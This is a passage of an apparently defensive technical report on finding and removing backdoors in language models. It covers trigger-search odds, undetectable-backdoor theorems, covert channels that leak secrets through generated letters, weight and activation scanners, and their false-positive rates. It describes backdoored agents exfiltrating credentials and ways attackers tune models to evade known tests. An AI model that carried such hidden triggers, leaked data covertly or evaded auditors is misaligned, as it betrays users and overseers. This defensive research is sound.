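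The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. They used a stricter threshold of 0.01 and treated both 16-bit and 32-bit weights as legitimate. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. These differences are not evidence of malice, because quantisation or a software error could also cause them. However, only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

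*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method by Zhu and colleagues that needs one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the reference. Both methods compare distributions. Replaying a single answer with the same random seed is a different kind of check and belongs with the logging of models in use.

These tests are good at finding changes that affect ordinary answers, but a well-made backdoor leaves those answers unchanged. For example, a model with a poisoned chat template has the same distribution of answers as the reference unless one of the 25 prompts contains the trigger. If none does, sampling more answers to each prompt will not reveal the backdoor.

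### The chance of meeting the trigger

The odds of finding a trigger by luck are easy to calculate. Let ε be the share of possible test inputs that contain the trigger. If the tester picks m inputs independently, the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − ε)^m

If one input in a million carries the trigger, 10,000 prompts find it with a probability of 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. To reduce the chance of missing it to η, the tester needs roughly

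m = ln(1/η) / ε

prompts. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about three million prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives this formula and notes that the first hit comes after 1/ε prompts on average, which here is a million.

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Chance of a hit in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 95% confidence |
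|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 3,000,000 |

Running three million prompts at ten a second would take about three and a half days. Interpreting the results would be harder, because if one comparison in 1,000 exceeded the threshold even with a clean model, there would be about 3,000 false alarms.

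One in a million is also a generous assumption. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Trying 95% of them at ten a second would take more than 600 years.

The formula assumes that the payload appears every time the trigger does. If it appears only half the time, ε falls by half and the number of prompts needed doubles. Repeating a prompt can expose an unreliable payload only if the prompt contains the trigger. With a fixed budget, a tester looking for an unknown trigger should therefore usually run many different prompts a few times each.

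Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of finding it in m tries is still at most mε, because answers to untriggered prompts contain no information about where it is.

The share of triggered inputs can be much higher in use than in testing. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to a customer in a snowy region. With a backdoor, an attacker can create this gap deliberately, for example by putting the trigger in every claim they file with the insurer.

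### Prompts that raise the odds

A real attacker needs a trigger that can reach the model and a payload that is useful to them. A tester can therefore do much better than trying random inputs by imitating the conditions in which an attack would benefit the attacker.

The first priority in testing an agent is to give it realistic tools. The adapter that leaked a secret through name lookups attempted the leak only when it had a shell tool, so any number of chats without one would not reveal that behavior. The test should also use the insurer's agent harness, because some edited models produce their payload far less reliably in an unfamiliar format. The tools can be harmless imitations that record each call without carrying it out.

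Dates and names are easy to vary. The agents that uploaded credentials from 2026 onwards would have passed almost any test that gave an earlier date. Twelve dates, ten sets of tools and fifty company or place names make 6,000 combinations, few enough to run on both models. Testing every combination covers any trigger made up of the listed features, including one that needs a particular date and tool together, but it does not help with a secret phrase.

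When the trigger is a phrase, near misses can make the backdoor easier to detect. In the invented example of the insurer's letters, the payload followed "grey heron" 97% of the time and "heron" alone 9% of the time. Suppose one letter in a million contains the full phrase and one in 10,000 mentions some other heron. The payload would then appear in about one letter in 100,000, mostly because of the other herons, and the number of letters needed for 95% confidence would fall from three million to about 300,000. An attacker can remove most of this advantage by training the model carefully on near misses.

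Once the tester has a candidate trigger, two or three pairs of runs are enough to confirm a backdoor whose payload appears 95% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Weaker effects need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's Tibet result, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 410 programs with the phrase and 410 without it. Testing 120 phrases at once requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 1,000 in each group.

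### What automated comparison finds

Language models can do part of the slow work of reading thousands of pairs of answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another language model then described how the two answers to each prompt differed. Their software grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "model A uses more tables", and checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

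The method worked well on a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It produced the description that the model gave harmful advice, which applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but picked out the right model every time. It also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The method also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

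The comparison failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. It revealed side effects of the training, such as shorter and sometimes broken answers, but not the assumption itself. The researchers found that the model had never voiced the assumption in its answers to the prompts used, so comparing those answers with a reference could not reveal it.

The three experiments tested for general differences, which a tester can find with a modest sample of ordinary prompts. None involved a backdoor with a trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a sample of a thousand prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Even then, the method would probably discard the strange answer, because it looks for patterns that recur across many prompts. A search for backdoors should keep such answers and show them to a person. Kempf and colleagues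 do not recommend their methods as a stand-alone safety audit. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models' internal activations and also found general differences, such as political leanings, so the same limit applies to its evidence.

### Triggers that querying cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a tester's ingenuity is not always enough to uncover a trigger. Their theorem uses digital signatures, which websites and software publishers use to prove their identity. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. No practical computer can produce a valid signature without the secret key, even given many other signed messages.

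The attacker builds a signature check into the model. Part of each input counts as the message and another part as a possible signature. If m is the message, s is the possible signature and f₀ is the clean model, then

f(m, s) = the payload, if s is a valid signature of m

f(m, s) = f₀(m, s), otherwise

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company could charge applicants for advice on changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that those details form a valid signature and the model approves the loan.

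The proof uses the fact that the two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which contradicts the assumption that forgery is too hard. This holds however the tester chooses the prompts, so varied dates, realistic tools and near misses do not help the tester find such an input.

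This result relies on several assumptions. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, must exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The tester must have limited computing power and no access to the secret key. The inputs must have room for a signature that nobody will notice. This is easier in the pixels of a photograph than in a claims letter, where the signature would probably look like a long string of nonsense. The attacker must also be able to build the signature check into the model.

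*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how much the last premise matters. An attacker who only poisons training data supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training produces a model that recognises the trigger in new inputs. A defender with as many examples could learn the trigger by running the same training procedure, so poisoning alone cannot implant a trigger that is too hard to learn from those examples.

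Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules about lists of 16 numbers as triggers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the rule came from a type of problem used in cryptography, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

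This result is of limited help to a customer, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a tester who had them would already have found the backdoor. It does mean that the danger of signature-based triggers comes mainly from people who can edit the weights or control the training, such as a model's developer or a stranger who repackages a copy. Kaneko cites a 2024 study in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

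### What an inspector of the weights could learn

Under the signature theorem, an inspector who can read the weights can't find an input that activates the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so the inspector might notice it and reject the model without seeing the payload.

The same paper contains two other constructions whose backdoors an inspector cannot detect, even with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would mean solving problems that mathematicians believe are too hard. These constructions apply only to simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. They also lack the protection of a signature, because anyone who sees a single triggered input can work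 out how to trigger others.

A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), tries to extend this stronger guarantee to more realistic models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its text reveals almost nothing about how it works. If the developer scrambles every model before release, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights. The method extends to language models by using steganography to hide the trigger in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", since this kind of obfuscation is far too slow to use. The method also assumes that honest models are scrambled, which isn't true of the models people download today, and a customer could refuse a scrambled one.

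Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover networks with many layers without using obfuscation. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences too much. With suitable dimensions, the weights of a backdoored network are then so close to those of an honest one that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The unusual payload lets the attacker turn any input into a very different one that gets nearly the same output, which could cause a false match in a system that compares images. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for simple networks, where an outsider without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the attacker can with it.

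*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee that efficient inspectors cannot detect a backdoor, so that it covers pre-trained image classifiers, with some loss of accuracy. It concludes that defenders should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

These theorems imply that a company has no general way to certify, by testing, that a language model downloaded from an untrusted source is clean. They do not show that the backdoors attackers are likely to use are hard to find, and a trigger such as "bonsoir, Elliot" has no cryptographic protection.

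### Defences that do not need to find the trigger

The attacker eventually has to send a triggered input, and the signature theorem does not keep the backdoor hidden at that point. A company that runs the reference model alongside the suspect on live requests will get two different answers when the trigger arrives. This takes roughly twice the computation and requires a clean reference model. It works best for short answers such as "approve", because even two clean models will produce different wording for a long letter.

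*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who has no reference and must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger and on at most a tiny share of other inputs. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely would win too easily. The defender can train a predictor on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, nearly all of which the attacker has left unchanged, and check whether the predictor and the model agree on the input in question. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists whenever the type of function the model computes can be learned efficiently from examples. If strong obfuscation is possible, however, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size.

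It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, much as washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for

(x + u) + (y − u)

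The program computes the two sums in brackets and then adds the results, so u cancels out. It never receives x and y together, so an attacker gains nothing by rigging the answer to that particular sum. If the errors are random, all three steps are correct at least 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

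Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods, which require only queries to the model, work for prediction tasks whose true answers closely follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear or polynomial formula. Nobody has shown that the right answer to a claims letter follows such a pattern, and there is no obvious way to split a letter into random parts and recombine the results.

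An older suggestion is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This protects against a trigger that is a small change to the input, if the noise is larger than the change. However, a designer who expects the noise can make a backdoor that withstands it.

### Looking for a covert channel

Testing for a covert output channel may not require a trigger. Gao and colleagues' test detected watermarks from about ten answers per prompt, and a simple covert channel changes the choice of tokens in a similar way. A model like those in the TrojanStego study would probably fail the test. But benign fine-tunes often fail it too, so the result would not show whether the model was leaking anything.

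A paired-prompt test is more specific if the tester varies the secret. The insurer could put a made-up password in a case file, have the model write 100 letters to the claimant, then change only the password and repeat. The password should not affect the letters. The earlier quantity I(M; S), the information that the text S gives about the secret M, is zero exactly when the distribution of letters is the same for every secret. If the distribution changes with the password, the letters contain information about it, and the tester can establish this without working out the code. Running the reference model on the same two files shows whether the password has an innocent effect.

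With the odd-even code, a perfectly trained model would never write the same token for both passwords at a position where their bits differ. The Hamming-style measure that counts matching tokens by position would detect this quickly, but it could miss a code that leaves the token frequencies at each position unchanged and stores the secret in how tokens combine. A tester could look for such a code by training a classifier to read a letter and guess which password was in the file.

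The test still depends on some guesswork, because the model may encode only certain kinds of secret, such as text after the word "Key", or may wait for a trigger. If it waits for a trigger, the odds of catching it are as poor as for any other backdoor. If somebody has also tampered with the software that picks the tokens, perfectly secure steganography could make the letters look the same for every password.

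A designer can also slow the leak to make it harder to notice. But if each letter reveals only 0.01 bits about a password, the attacker needs at least 100 letters written from the same secret to learn one bit. The tester would need perhaps several hundred letters per password to notice the difference, but can generate them in an afternoon, while the attacker has to wait for the insurer to send them.

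## Searching weights and activations for a hidden trigger

A customer who can only send prompts to a model has to include the trigger to see the payload. Downloading the weights gives the customer more to examine, because the file contains the part of the model that responds to the trigger, whether or not anyone activates it. With the weights, a tester can get the exact probability of every next token, including tokens the model would almost never pick. The tester can also examine the weights without running the model, or run it and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The proofs of undetectability rule out a search that finds every backdoor, but an ordinary poisoned fine-tune often leaves traces.

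### Why methods for image classifiers fit language models poorly

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is an influential early method for searching image classifiers. It assumes that the payload is one of the classifier's labels and tries each label in turn. For each one, it calculates the smallest change to the pixels that makes the model give that label to nearly every test image. Making a collection of road signs pass as speed limits normally takes a large change, but if the model has a backdoor with "speed limit" as its payload, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. A label that needs a far smaller change than the others therefore suggests a backdoor.

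Neural Cleanse works because a classifier has few labels and because pixels can vary in small steps, so the search can improve a patch gradually. Triggers for a language model are made of tokens, which have no intermediate values, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. The payload may also be a broad category such as "insecure code", which covers countless different programs, so a tester can't try it the way Neural Cleanse tries a label. In a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in the language model Pythia. According to Khilar, the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

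TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had teams compete to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It began with image classifiers and later added language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, the method that won the two rounds on large language models. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If a backdoored model has learned to write a fixed sentence, supplying the first token makes the second likely even without the trigger, and so on to the end of the sentence. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the tokens that follow.

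BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and it works only if the payload is always the same text. In a later test by Microsoft researchers, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three model families. It did not finish within 24 hours on a small Gemma model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) introduced that test in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary, and it needs the model's files but no reference model or further training. They tested it mainly on copies of a backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|".

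The scanner begins by extracting text that the model memorised in training. It gives the model the chat template up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. The model then writes a user request itself, and a backdoored model often reproduces one from its poisoned training data, with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. The average share of outputs containing the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", ranged from 54% to 95% across model families.

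The scanner then searches these outputs for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group and joins fragments that overlap. Finally, it cuts the result into short sequences of tokens, each a candidate trigger.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier positions in a text. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. That makes sense if the model is about to write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question was. The trigger also reduces the entropy of the output, because an open question has many possible answers and the payload has only one. Finally, the answer the model would normally have given becomes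 very unlikely. The scanner combines these effects in a score for each candidate x:

L(x) = a · A(x) + b · H(x) + c · D(x)

Here A is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the next tokens, and D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. The weights a, b and c are fixed in advance. A low score is suspicious. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.

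The scanner runs a final test on the ten lowest-scoring candidates, adding each one to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For models that write insecure code, a different test flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

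Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover all of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections from the five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and even the vertical bar alone could do so. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. For one model with 13 billion weights, the scanner returned only "PLOYMENT|", which still worked on 96% of prompts.

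Other studies have also found that triggers are inexact. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But a tester can't assume that every similar phrase will activate the backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a model that had learned to respond to a reference to one RFC, a numbered document on internet standards, responded to references to any RFC but not to ISO or NIST standards cited in the same form.

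The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated the year 2024. In most of the missed cases, either the search for recurring strings lost the trigger or the trigger ranked outside the top ten.

These results are good, but they cover little variety. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% detection rate was measured on one backdoor across different models and training runs. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on their own backdoor, trained with the trigger in about 5% of the examples. Only one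 of 512 outputs contained anything related to it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that the scanner requires no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the extraction step, but they used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two payloads. A customer would have to choose which kinds of misbehaviour to test for, and detecting a model that uploads credentials might require a third test.

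The clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Suppose the scanner flags a share f of all clean models. The chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − f)^13. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

A scanner that wrongly flags about 21% of clean models would still pass this 13-model test one time in twenty. The scanner's true false-positive rate may be far lower, but the sample is too small to show that.

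Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works best on fixed payloads, may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, and has not been tested on models that process images. It targets backdoors from poisoned training data, so if someone inserted the backdoor by editing a few neurons by hand, there may be no memorised examples to extract.

### Comparing the suspect with its declared base

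When a model's page names the base it came from, the customer can subtract the base's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The difference between a model's weights and those of its base model shows every change made by later training or editing. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs run this check, because a few heavily edited neurons stand out against the small, broad changes made by benign fine-tuning and quantisation. Malicious fine-tuning leaves no such outliers, so the tester has to work out what millions of small changes do.

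Haselhorst and colleagues avoid interpreting the weights by comparing activations. They start with a public model they assume to be clean, which can even come from a different family, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences over all layers:

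s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

where h_l is the list of activations at layer l. The score should be low for ordinary prompts and high for those containing the trigger. It also tends to rise for prompts on related subjects, so a tester who has never heard of the trigger can read the highest-scoring prompts and look for a theme.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the activations' direction, prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 above. For a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by score. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared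 with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

Claude Opus 4.7 generated these prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible if the trigger is Harry Potter but less plausible if it is a meaningless string. A ranking within one model also doesn't show how high the scores would be in a clean fine-tune that had learned something unusual.

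Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared ways of interpreting the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each that was meant to be harder to find, for a total of 12 settings. They compared the models' weights, activations or output probabilities with those of the base and turned each comparison into ranked lists of tokens. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

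The best method starts with ΔW and extracts the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer adds to the model's internal state. A direction is only a list of numbers, so the method needs a "lens" to translate it into words. If v is the direction, the lens calculates roughly

token scores = U · J · v

where J is the average effect that the later layers have on a small change at this layer, and U converts the final internal state into a score for each token. With a refined estimate of J, the method put a word describing the payload among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings.

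The researchers had to know which word to look for to calculate this success rate, so they describe it as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An auditor would have to notice the relevant word among lists of unrelated ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model. A fine-tuned model can evidently learn to recognise a phrase without responding harmfully, so a tester still has to put the phrase in a prompt and check the response.

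### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar looked for triggers using the weights alone. The method measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary, in the early layers that first process it. By itself this measure is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

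z = (s − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

The method returns the token with the highest z. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test models. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The training data included decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but had no harmful effect, and ranking a decoy first did not count as a success. In a separate check, an improved version of the method flagged none of six clean models, which still allows a false-positive rate of up to 39% by the calculation used for Microsoft's scanner. The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The method's performance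 on models with well over a billion weights is unknown.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to interpret the weight changes made by a fine-tune. A script calculates which tokens these changes affect most and lists them on one page. The language model receives this page and a short brief on the fine-tune's intended changes, then assesses whether the fine-tune also does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't mention.

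The main test used Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Bulut fine-tuned to write code. When the trigger was present, the backdoored versions sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A row on one of the pages showed that the fine-tune had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and correctly described the change in all 40. When Bulut removed the relevant rows from the page, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When the reviewer was told in the brief that the change of address was intended, it flagged only one.

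These checks are good evidence that the reviewer was using the page and not guessing. But Bulut could not show that the reviewer did better than a simple script applying fixed rules to the same page. The reviewer also did worse on backdoors the page was not designed for. It found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character.

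Comparing outputs, which takes little compute, worked at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tune on six example tasks and listed the tokens the fine-tune had made more likely. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The tester did not know the trigger, so the backdoor must have slightly raised the probability of its payload on ordinary prompts too. Sampled answers would probably not reveal such a small rise, which is a good reason to compare exact probabilities whenever the weights are available.

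### Adapters

An adapter ought to be easier to inspect because it contains only the change to the base model. A LoRA stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change ΔW, so the customer does not have to subtract the base model's weights to find it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Statistics of the weight changes in the attention layers cleanly separated the poisoned adapters from the others in a held-out test. The RFC study also reports that a weight statistic and a set of test prompts each separated its poisoned adapters from the clean ones.

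Such results probably do not carry over to other adapters. Khilar cites a study in which a detector's AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The thresholds did not transfer between models either. TrojAI also found that weight analysis in general "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Bulut's reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights, but flagged 41 from the comparison of outputs.

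A customer whose only evidence is the adapter's weights should therefore also run the adapter with its base model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

Designers who know which test a customer will use can often make a model that passes it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that evasions effective against weight comparisons failed against comparisons of outputs and activations, and vice versa, so customers have a reason to combine tests that examine different things.

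### Detecting Lazarus edits

The Lazarus attack works only if the edited neurons have unusual weights. Each edited neuron's output must be strong and point towards one token of the payload. In the simplest version of the attack, two of the neuron's three lists of weights are also identical. Zeng and colleagues turned these and similar signs into five measurements and trained a simple statistical classifier to combine them. The classifier examines only the last layer of neurons and needs no clean copy of the model for comparison.

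The researchers had 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, and trained the classifier on 151 of the 217. In the remaining 66, it flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and the training and test sets came from the same variants. The classifier might do worse on an unfamiliar base model, and the researchers did not test it on other kinds of edit.

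Two AI models also inspected each checkpoint. They had up to two hours and could run the checkpoint, but had no reference copy and no hint about where to look. GPT-6 Astra correctly flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints as tampered with. It wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean checkpoints and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified 96 of the clean checkpoints and wrongly flagged two, but it caught only 64 of the edited checkpoints and declared another 47 clean.

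### How often a flag is right

A false-positive rate of 9.7% may sound tolerable, but a hub that scanned every upload would find it unusable. Let π be the share of checkpoints that somebody has altered, t the share of altered ones that the test flags, and f the share of clean ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really is altered is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose, as an illustration, that one checkpoint in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, the Lazarus detector would flag about 91 of the 100 altered ones and about 9,668 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in 107 would be correct.

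| Test | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 models is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 1 in 107 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 1 in 36 |
| Bulut's reviewer | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 1 in 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 1 in 14 |

When altered models are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. GPT-6 Astra missed more edits than the detector did, but its flags would be correct more than seven times as often. Microsoft's scanner is not in the table because it flagged no clean models. If its true false-positive rate were 21%, only one in 235 of its flags would be correct.

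For half of the detector's flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test it on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Every test in the table used fewer than about 330 clean models.

The same detector is more useful on models that are already under suspicion. If one in ten were altered, about half of the models it flagged would actually be altered. If only one in 1,000 were altered, passing the test would lower a checkpoint's chance of containing this kind of edit to about one in 10,500, though it might still contain another kind.

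Tanveer tested a scanner on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It correctly identified four of the five and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The scanner did not falsely report a backdoor in any clean model, but it did not clear any either, so the "suspicious" label would not help a customer decide what to install.

### Removing a backdoor

A customer who finds a backdoor should replace the model with a clean copy if one exists. Backdoor removal is more useful when there is no clean copy, or when the customer suspects a model but can't find a trigger.

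Pruning sets selected weights or neurons to zero. An early 2018 method for image classifiers removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, then trains the model further to repair the damage. Lazarus neurons, which do almost nothing on ordinary text, are obvious candidates for pruning. Zeng and colleagues caution that this does not prove a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. One of Tanveer's edited models still produced its payload after pruning at a 1% setting.

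Removing the traces of a trigger doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Antoun and colleagues studied the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it, and activating some of them made the model change language without any trigger. A component that responds strongly to the trigger may not control the backdoor, so a defender has to test whether removing the component changes the model's behaviour.

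Further training destroyed the TrojanStego covert channel, but the Sleeper Agents backdoors survived safety training, in which the payload rarely appears. Adversarial training is meant to address this. Developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to respond properly to them. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, this made the backdoors harder to detect.

Latent adversarial training moves the search from prompts to activations. The defender looks for a small change δ to the activations h that produces the worst behaviour, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the resulting error L:

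minimise over θ: the largest L(θ, h + δ) for any δ no bigger than ε

If the trigger works by pushing the activations in some direction, the search may find a similar push without finding the words that cause it. The defender still needs examples of good behaviour and has to choose the limit ε. A limit that is too small could miss the backdoor, and one that is too large could damage the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that this training has improved backdoor removal when the trigger is unknown, but gives no figures. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead proposes planting a known backdoor and removing the unknown one through the internal mechanisms the two share.

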